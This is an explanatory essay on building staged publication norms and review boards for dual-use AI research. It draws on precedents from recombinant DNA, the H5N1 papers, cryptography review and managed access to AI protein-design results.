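# Building publication norms and research review for dual-use AI, starting from near-term cases

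## What is being proposed, and why start with near-term cases?

Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. Much artificial intelligence (AI) research is dual-use, and the field has few settled ways of deciding what to publish, when and to whom. One proposal is to introduce review boards, industry partnerships and publication norms in stages. They would first cover research on attacks and on surveillance, where the harm is already visible. Later they would extend to fundamental research relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

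Suppose a laboratory has built a system that can imitate any speaker's voice, and must decide how much of the paper and code to release. The system could give patients who have lost their speech a voice like their own, but a fraudster could also use it to telephone an accounts department in the voice of the company's director. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of voice synthesis as its example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. Criminals could use it for spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), and propagandists could use it for disinformation. The report also identifies some value in openness, since the security testers whom organisations pay to probe their defences would want the same tool.

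### Between full publication and secrecy

A group can choose how openly to publish its research. It can describe its achievement in vague terms, add pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm for human readers), or go as far as releasing source code, a trained model and tutorials. Many groups already stop between these extremes, for example by releasing code without the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well. Brundage and colleagues observed that the less a group shares, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to recreate the capability. Sharing less shuts out some malicious users, but it also slows other researchers and legitimate applications.

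The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on AI, cybersecurity and nanotechnology, took up the question at its 2019 strategy meeting. A few months earlier the AI company OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, the report of that meeting, listed delay, partial release and release to selected groups as options, and suggested that each result could have a release plan of its own. For the voice system, the choices would look roughly like this:

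| Option | What the laboratory does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Releases paper, code and trained model | Others can check the work, build on it and develop detectors | Anyone can misuse the system at once |
| Delay | Releases everything after some months | Defenders gain time to prepare | Colleagues wait, and a rival may publish first |
| Partial release | Describes the method but keeps back the model or a key component | Misuse takes more skill | Others find the result harder to reproduce |
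| Staged release | Publishes in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse | Evidence from one step informs the next | An early version may be good enough for fraud |
| Managed access | Gives the model only to vetted users, under conditions | The laboratory can limit use or end it | The laboratory decides who counts as legitimate |
| Secrecy | Publishes nothing | Misusers get the least help | Science loses peer review, and others repeat the work |

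Coordinated disclosure is a different arrangement, suited to a researcher who has found a flaw in someone else's product. The researcher first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed time.

Too much openness invites misuse and accidents, while too much secrecy makes it harder for newcomers to enter the field and can hold back defences, such as research on detecting faked recordings. Duettmann and colleagues also warned in 2019 that an organisation might cite social responsibility as a reason for secrecy in order to protect its intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues had raised the same worry a year earlier. They asked anyone who restricts publication to state the reasons publicly so that others can judge them, a rule that supporters of both open science and precaution can hold laboratories to.

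Pre-publication review means assessing a result's possible harms before its authors publish it. In the lightest form, the authors work through a checklist. A larger organisation may have an internal board. The heaviest form is an external review board, a standing group with a mandate to assess research projects or results and to advise, require changes or refuse approval. The 2019 Foresight report also suggested a "red team" service, a panel of technical experts, social scientists and science fiction writers that would help authors, peer reviewers and funders think through what a project might lead to.

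Researchers using a checklist would probably identify the voice system's potential for fraud, since the misuse is obvious. But the checklist would not settle whether banks should receive the model early to test their own security, or how long they need. Those questions require people from outside the laboratory. However, heavy procedures can tempt researchers to find ways around them, and a compulsory paragraph on risks can become a formality. Writing down how a result could do harm may even give people ideas they would not otherwise have had. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

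Any formal procedure rests on publication norms, the shared expectations in a research community about what its members publish, when, in what detail and to whom. In machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems improve through experience), the prevailing norm favours openness. Duettmann and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that the field had changed its habits before, when researchers moved to open-access publishing despite pressure to stay with traditional journals. That precedent is weak here because open access gave authors more readers, whereas a norm of restraint would require them to give something up.

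### Where the proposal comes from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has 26 authors, from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and elsewhere. It grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017 and covers only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It suggests three mechanisms for handling the publication of research, all as questions for further study.

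Pre-publication risk assessment would mean considering what might happen if a capability became widely available, then deciding how open to be about the research. The authors suggested digital security and adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learning systems) as possible areas for it. They also asked whether such measures would be premature before AI was more widely used in critical systems.

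Central access licensing would let customers use a capability on a provider's servers without receiving the code. The provider could cap the speed of use, which makes large-scale fraud harder, and could forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it a clear legal remedy. The proposal itself lists several weaknesses. Well-intentioned researchers, like everyone else outside the provider, can't inspect the technology. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers to many queries. Licensing also concentrates power in the providers, and some participants in the Oxford workshop considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

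The third mechanism was a sharing regime, in which results go only to organisations that meet certain criteria, such as good information security or consent to random inspection. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of AI methods for offensive hacking, which trusted organisations could use to find vulnerabilities. If the group concluded that wider circulation would do no harm, the researchers would publish the methods.

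In a post on the report, OpenAI, a leading developer, presented risk assessment before publication and selective sharing as potential solutions. It thus publicly supported considering both measures, but this support was hardly independent, because three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI.

Little in this concerned AGI. The conclusion briefly discussed much more capable systems and urged that preparation begin before graver kinds of misuse became possible. The idea of using easier cases to prepare for harder ones is more explicit in a second document from 2018. *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from that year's Foresight meeting, recommended early cooperation on concrete, lower-stakes issues to create precedents and infrastructure for later cooperation. The meeting's participants included researchers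 from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain.

They were mainly concerned about a race between states or companies to build AGI, and they suggested building trust through shared frameworks, curricula and benchmarks. They did not propose a review board, but they listed the publication mechanisms of Brundage and colleagues among the ideas worth investigating. They also sketched a possible sequence in which researchers and companies would set soft safety norms, the community would shun those who ignored them, and official enforcement would follow. The staged proposal for publication therefore combines tools from one document with an order of work from the other. Neither document includes a trial of the combination.

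### The argument and what would count against it

Four claims carry the argument:

1. The harms of attacks and surveillance are visible today, so people can agree on what needs review more easily than they could for AGI.
2. Work on real cases gives a review body expertise, tested procedures and the trust of researchers.
3. Expertise, procedures and trust carry over to research with higher stakes.
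4. A body founded only once the stakes were high would come too late.

All four claims are at least largely empirical. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that the harm a review prevents outweighs the loss of openness and speed. A committed defender of open science could accept all four claims and still reject the proposal.

The claim about visible harm has some support. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, noted that the problems people call near-term tend to be concrete, specific and already fairly well understood. But a harm that everyone can see today may not have been visible when the research was published. The 2019 Foresight report gives the example of multi-armed bandit algorithms, which choose between options while learning which works best. Researchers who studied them in the late twentieth century could hardly have foreseen their use in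 social media decades later. Even when a system's uses are visible, people may disagree about whether they are harmful. One person may see a face-recognition system as a policing tool, while another sees the same system as an instrument of repression. A simple test would be to give independent reviewers a mix of papers on attacks, surveillance and AGI. If they disagreed about the first two as much as about AGI, the reason for starting with those two would be much weaker.

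Testing whether a board improves with practice is hard. One could compare the accuracy of its early and later forecasts of misuse, but when a board holds back a result and no misuse follows, nobody can tell whether the board prevented harm or there was none to prevent. Trust is easier to observe. If researchers who had been through review began to avoid it, that would count against the claim that practice builds trust.

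The claim that norms developed on near-term cases will carry over to higher stakes has the weakest support, and the Foresight participants themselves doubted it. Duettmann and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people's usual compliance with social norms when little is at stake is not good enough for AGI. They considered it unclear how such norms would fare when the stakes are high and nobody has the chance to learn from mistakes. Rules on conflicts of interest and secure handling of manuscripts should still transfer, because they depend little on a paper's subject. Willingness to accept a refusal is less certain to transfer. The claim would be weakened if companies followed a norm while it was easy to follow but dropped it once a result had great commercial or military value, or if an experienced board handled high-stakes cases no better than a new one. Fundamental research poses a further difficulty,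 because it may have no specific misuse for a reviewer to identify.

The 2018 white paper discussed plans that would need to be in place five to ten years before a possible power struggle over AGI. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) similarly described a closing window of opportunity, because AI policy was still a young field whose framings and interests would become more rigid with time. Both are judgements about the future more than findings. Evidence that governments or companies had set up competent review bodies within months, during a crisis, would undermine the claim that a late start is too late. Starting early also carries a risk, since a board may lock in the wrong categories and then defend them.

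The five-to-ten-year figure is hard to reconcile with gradualism. Plans made in 2018 would have served for a contest between 2023 and 2028, and plans made in late 2026 would serve for one between 2031 and 2036. Anyone who expects AGI sooner than that has reason to doubt that there is time to proceed case by case. The white paper also cites the poor record of committees in designing and executing long-term, multi-step plans as one reason to doubt that Western governments and institutions could lead on AGI. That caution applies to gradualism too, because growing a review board over many years into a guardian of AGI research is itself a long-term, multi-step plan.

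### People who worry about present AI and people who worry about future AI

Agreement on near-term cases would have to include people who disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Writers on AI and society often describe two camps, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called this divide a mistake. In their view, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, which gives people who fear future systems a reason to take part in present work. They also suggested that people with present concerns could benefit from the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Their claim supports the staged proposal only in a general way, since early choices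 can also make later outcomes worse.

Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels. "Near-term" and "long-term", they argued, run together four separate matters:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with today's systems or with much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the problem.
- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

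Each is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. Products that use today's technology and need large amounts of data, for example, may change privacy norms for a very long time, so a present capability can have a long-term impact. Confusing the four can also lead to objections that don't address the original argument. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

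On their account, the deeper disagreement may be about whether to prioritize more certain harms or more extreme ones. Those who want to work on well-understood problems find the extreme scenarios too speculative. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Those who prioritize the largest possible harms must accept more speculation. A review board that jumped from face recognition to AGI research would face more advanced systems, less certain harm, and possibly far greater harm, all at once. It could instead make one of these changes at a time, for instance by reviewing research on attacks that have much larger consequences but use familiar technology. If its review process then failed, the board would have a better idea of which change was responsible.

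Stix and Maas offered the two camps a way to act together without settling their differences. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means agreeing on a practice while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Such agreements are suitable when the dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas counted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the achievements such agreements had made possible.

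The first example on Stix and Maas's list of AI policies was norms for spreading research with salient misuses. One person may support a more cautious rule because criminals could exploit a result or because it could harm vulnerable groups, while another may support the same rule out of concern about the eventual open development of advanced AI. Stix and Maas also saw common ground in limits on technologies that let authorities or companies shape people's behaviour without accountability. Some people object to surveillance and manipulation today, while others worry that one generation might use technology to fix its values in place for all later ones.

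The paper lists several limits of such an agreement. Because it leaves out the reasons behind it, no one has established where it ends, and this can make it brittle. Members of a review board, for example, could work well together on hacking tools for years and then split over the first paper that threatens nobody today but might hasten AGI. The agreement is also a stopgap, and may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, it may be only a vague principle, like a pledge to "ensure responsible AI development", which binds nobody to anything. If the two camps are to build review together, they should start with rules specific enough to be kept or broken, such as one requiring authors to notify an affected company a fixed number of days before publication.

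### Attacks and surveillance as first cases

Adversarial research is research on attacking AI systems, or on using AI to attack other systems. Surveillance research is about identifying, tracking or profiling people, and its best-known example is face recognition. Both have recognisable victims, and reviewers can study existing systems. AGI-relevant research, by contrast, is fundamental work, such as new training methods or the automation of AI research, that could bring AGI closer whatever its first application.

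Research on attacks is also a good starting point because computer security already has practices that AI researchers can adopt. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the affected parties before publishing widely, which leaves time for a patch. They often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit, and leading conferences include such considerations in their submission criteria. The finder gets credit, and users get a safer product. Publication then helps even the people at risk, because it tells them what to repair.

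Surveillance research differs from research on attacks because a surveillance system can do harm while working as designed. An attack does harm because a system has failed, and engineers can often correct the failure. When a repressive government uses face recognition, there is no flaw for researchers to report or a vendor to fix, and a more accurate system does more harm. Delaying publication also achieves less, because no patch is on the way, although it may give legislators or the affected groups time to respond. Reviewers have to ask who will use the system, on whom, and under what safeguards. Brundage and colleagues observed that the same surveillance tools can be used to catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. They also expected that states' growing ability to detect crime with AI would do nothing to prevent abuses by authoritarian governments.

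A board that began with only attacks would therefore learn a lot about timing but very little about judging purposes and users. That is a reason to include surveillance from the start, even though it will be harder to agree on and the board will have fewer early successes.

This contrast has exceptions, since some attacks have no obvious fix. Brundage and colleagues left open what the equivalent of a patch would be for an AI system, and they expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from intrusion. The voice system manipulates people, and no software update will stop an employee from believing a familiar voice. Some surveillance also has a partial technical remedy. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result without revealing their data to one another, so it could allow a system to recognise faces or flag suspects without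 its operator collecting the underlying records. In many cases, though, these methods require several orders of magnitude more computation, and an operator who wants the records has no reason to use such methods.

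## Have other fields built review of risky research step by step?

The staged proposal assumes that a review body can start with a narrow set of cases, learn from them and take on harder ones later. Biology and cryptography are good tests of that assumption because review in both fields began with one narrow kind of research, long enough ago to see what became of the review. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues have already studied biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology to advise AI laboratories, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They considered the norms in these fields more mature than those in AI, but still imperfect and limited.

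### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The committee asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, until someone had assessed the hazards. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers generally kept to it.

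In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that nobody had yet put recombinant DNA techniques to practical use. The participants agreed almost unanimously that every experiment should include containment in its design. Physical containment means barriers such as sealed cabinets, while biological containment means using weakened organisms that can't survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The participants wanted precautions to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved.

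NIH issued guidelines on this model in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Each institution must register a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules, institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Members of the public can obtain these reports under freedom of information law.

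The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered these companies, but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. The feared accidents did not happen, and from 1978 NIH loosened the guidelines in stages until most experiments needed only light precautions.

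Scholars still disagree about the meeting's wider lessons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The history is partly encouraging for the staged proposal. Scientists acted before any accident, NIH had guidelines in place within two years of the letter, and the local committees still exist. But the biologists started with strict rules for an unfamiliar technique and relaxed them later, which is the opposite of the order proposed for AI. Researchers may find that order easier to accept than mild rules that become stricter. The Asilomar rules also governed how scientists did their experiments and left them free to publish the results. The organisers had kept deliberate misuse, including biological weapons, off the agenda.

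NIH now intends to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August, proposes extending their coverage from genetic engineering to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause disease in people. NIH held six regional listening sessions before drafting the new policy and is accepting comments until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. This expansion from a narrow technique to a broad field is deliberate, much as the staged proposal recommends, but it has taken nearly 50 years.

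### The bird flu papers

The US government turned its attention to deliberate misuse after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to vaccines. The committee also recommended a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity the same year. The board could advise officials, researchers and journals but could not give them orders.

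The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

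In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board changed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

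By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the scientists had finished the experiments and Fouchier had described his at a conference. The board could influence only how much the journals printed. Its first recommendation also depended on getting the omitted details to vaccine researchers and health authorities, but officials had no working system for this. The Dutch government had more power than the board, since it required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad.

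The board was seven years old by then but had reviewed few manuscripts. The best known, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the board supported its publication. A board that reviews a difficult paper only once every few years will learn slowly. This supports the staged proposal, because research on attacks and surveillance could give an AI review board a regular supply of ordinary cases. It also supports building the means of restricted sharing before the first hard case arrives.

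### From review to prohibition

After the bird flu dispute, US policy on risky biological research changed seven times in fourteen years.

| Date | What came before | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | The bird flu dispute | Agencies must screen the research they fund for seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed germs and toxins |
| September 2014 | The 2012 policy for agencies | Universities and other institutions must carry out similar screening |
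| October 2014 | Accidents with anthrax, flu and smallpox in federal laboratories | The government pauses funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Three years of deliberation | Funding resumes, with a special review for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | The covid-19 pandemic and a fresh study by the advisory board | A single policy combines the two kinds of review, with effect from May 2025 |
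| May 2025 | A change of administration | Executive Order 14292 suspends funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and orders a replacement for the 2024 policy |
| July 2026 | The executive order | The government prohibits such funding permanently and sets up a new review for borderline projects |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classifies it as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the reconstruction of an extinct germ. The government would therefore no longer fund work like the 1918 flu reconstruction, which its own board had no objection to publishing in 2005.

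Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal money after several checks. The lead scientist first declares in writing whether the project meets the definition. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five members with relevant expertise, then helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the committee must add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single independent body for the whole government reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides. Each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is free of such risks. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five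 years.

These powers apply mainly to the experiments. On publication, the policy contains little more than a suggestion that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous work.

Most computational research, including most AI research on biology, currently falls outside these controls, which are the strictest review system biologists have. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the software designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A scientist who then proposes to make one of the designs in a laboratory may come under the full policy. A White House office will convene a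 group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

The prohibition is controversial. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists warned that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. People also disagree about how precisely the government should define what it prohibits. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, described the change to an approach based on the work's potential consequences. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the room for judgement, because no list can cover everything that research might produce. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)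 instead urged agencies to adopt objective criteria. An AI review board would face the same choice. With a list, researchers know in advance whether they need review, but work that nobody foresaw goes unreviewed.

As of October 2026, the new system is incomplete. Agencies have until mid-January 2027, 180 days from 20 July, to issue their own guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until that guidance and the new review procedures are in place. Privately funded research remains largely outside the policy, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping dangerous work by every American organisation would take further legislation.

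### Voluntary review of cryptography

Cryptographers agreed to prior review after a series of clashes with the government over secrecy. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) describes how the clashes began. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. He signed the warning as an ordinary member of the society, and the NSA's director later denied any attempt to suppress scholarly work. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret. Disclosing it could have brought him a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After protests, the office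 lifted the order within a few months.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no access to classified information and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

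*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) recommended that authors send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the President's science adviser. They could still publish if they lost the appeal.

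Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, doubted that reviewers could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau compared the new arrangement to the NIH rules of 1976, under which, in her view, biologists had lost their freedom from government control.

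By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA found a security problem in two of them and settled both to the satisfaction of everyone involved. These are good results, but they cover only the first year or two, and authors who expected trouble were free not to submit. The procedure also had unusual advantages, none of which machine learning shares. Wallerstein estimated that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge the papers.

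The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. It worried that a paper reporting a radical breakthrough might get through, especially because the security review ran at the same time as the journal's own. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the agency and to outside experts for comment on the same day, so copies would have been circulating for weeks by the time an official objected.

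A public funder had more control over authors. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American basic research, awarded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to this wording when the foundation was preparing a grant for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest, and they negotiated a milder version.

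There is less evidence about why the voluntary scheme faded. The most likely explanation is that companies and researchers abroad took up cryptography, and electronic networks made papers easy to copy. In 1989, for instance, the NSA objected to the publication of a paper by the Xerox cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. The underlying conflict continued, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) listed review clauses in research contracts, NSA checks on conference material and export controls among its causes. Officials had applied the export rules even to scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

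### Managed access to the protein-design results

In 2025 a group of AI researchers and biosecurity specialists tried a form of restricted sharing that had been missing from the bird flu dispute. Companies that make custom DNA check customers' orders for sequences that resemble known toxins or pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin for a workshop on AI safety. They sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A White House biosecurity official at the workshop advised them not to distribute their paper.

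The researchers then borrowed the practice of coordinated disclosure from software security. They worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to improve the screening software, and published only once the improvements were in wide use. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* that October. The study was computational and nobody made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so it remains unclear how many would have been toxic.

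The paper itself could still have helped someone evade screening. The researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted full transparency while others urged restraint. They published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement, which divides the material into several tiers by how dangerous it could be, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

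Researchers who want access must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist and whether the research is relevant. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, with non-disclosure terms, before they receive anything. Under the arrangement, material can be released once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme in perpetuity.

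This is a careful solution for a single paper. Other scientists can check and extend the work, and the people who made the discovery no longer decide who sees it. But most public information about the scheme comes from Microsoft, which helped design it and funds it. Microsoft's account gives no figures for applications or refusals and mentions no right of appeal, which even the cryptographers had in 1981. A group with similar design tools could also try to repeat the work without applying to IBBIS.

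Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard, and hopes other fields will copy the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes similar controls for the design tools themselves, and other researchers have suggested sorting pathogen data into five levels of risk.

### Plans, shocks and enforcement

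Very little of this growth followed a plan. The exceptions are the extension of dual-use screening to universities in 2014 and NIH's current proposal. The government mostly widened its controls after something had gone wrong or caused alarm. The cryptography scheme never widened, and the protein-design arrangement is too new to judge.

Still, early work was useful when a shock came. Wain-Hobson pointed out that most of the seven categories in the 2026 policy had already appeared in the Fink committee's 2004 report, so officials who needed a definition quickly already had one. The case for starting early with AI may therefore depend more on having tested definitions and procedures ready for a crisis than on a timetable for expanding a board's remit, which a crisis would probably overturn.

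Enforcement has depended mainly on money. Universities comply with NIH because they need its grants, which it can withhold. The biosecurity board had no such power, the NSA relied on authors' goodwill, and IBBIS can refuse access only to what it holds. The companies that lead AI research do not depend on federal grants, so a board would need contracts or legislation to bind them.

The controls also weakened for different reasons. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA because experience suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, which is how a learning process should work. Voluntary review of cryptography probably lapsed because the field grew too large and international for it. Policy on dangerous pathogens has swung between restriction and permission, and officials have sometimes replaced a scheme before anyone could learn whether it worked. For example, the 2024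 policy gave institutions a year to prepare and took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after the President ordered its replacement.

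## When does delaying or withholding a result reduce harm?

The ten-month delay to the protein-design paper was useful because it gave DNA companies time to fix the weakness in their screening software. Other results have no fix, or someone else will publish them within weeks. A review board has to tell these cases apart before it decides whether to delay or withhold a result.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a publication would help people who want to misuse a result with how much it would help people trying to prevent the misuse. The comparison leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth and faster research, so a review board could conclude that a paper would slightly increase misuse and still approve it for those benefits.

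### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication adds little danger if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. An intelligence service could probably build its own voice-imitation system, for example, but a small gang of fraudsters probably could not. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

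Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they keep up with the research and understand it, and on how much money, equipment and further knowledge they would need. Some can use defensive knowledge in their attacks. For example, a fraudster with a copy of a program that detects fake voices can train a fake voice to get past it.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what the laboratory releases. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. A trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. The scientific idea is most useful to expert groups that were close to discovering it. A board worried about petty fraud should therefore focus more on the code and the trained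 voice model than on the theory.

Defenders may also already know what a publication would warn them about. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody has noticed the one being reported, but it is redundant when the misuse is obvious. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well discover a result before any attacker does.

If the result is new to defenders, its value to them depends on three further things:

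- **Effort:** how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers currently have weaker incentives to work on defence than on attack, so a published attack will not necessarily attract a fix. The paper also gives the opposing view, that attacks deserve more attention while researchers still don't understand the main threats.
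- **Solutions:** whether an effective defence exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works.
- **Spread:** how easily the defence reaches everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it for all its users at once, but replacing door locks takes action by every building's owner.

### Why AI may differ from software flaws

Many of the arguments in the early debate about publishing AI research came from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly because they expected malicious actors to build such models anyway and thought defenders needed to study one.

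These arguments often hold for software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help people defend themselves, for example by building better bunkers.

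AI misuse often exploits social habits that are too useful to abandon. For example, criminals have already imitated a chief executive's voice to trick a company over the telephone. Software might detect such fakes, but it could require monitoring calls and paying for a lot of computing power, and it could sometimes flag genuine speakers.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens. The question is still open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, but it lists many unanswered questions about the balance between attack and defence.

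The software analogy also fits some AI research well. *AVISE* (2026) presents tools for testing the security of AI systems and defends their release by arguing that otherwise only malicious actors would have sophisticated tools. That argument is more convincing here than for voice imitation, because vendors can often fix the systems being tested.

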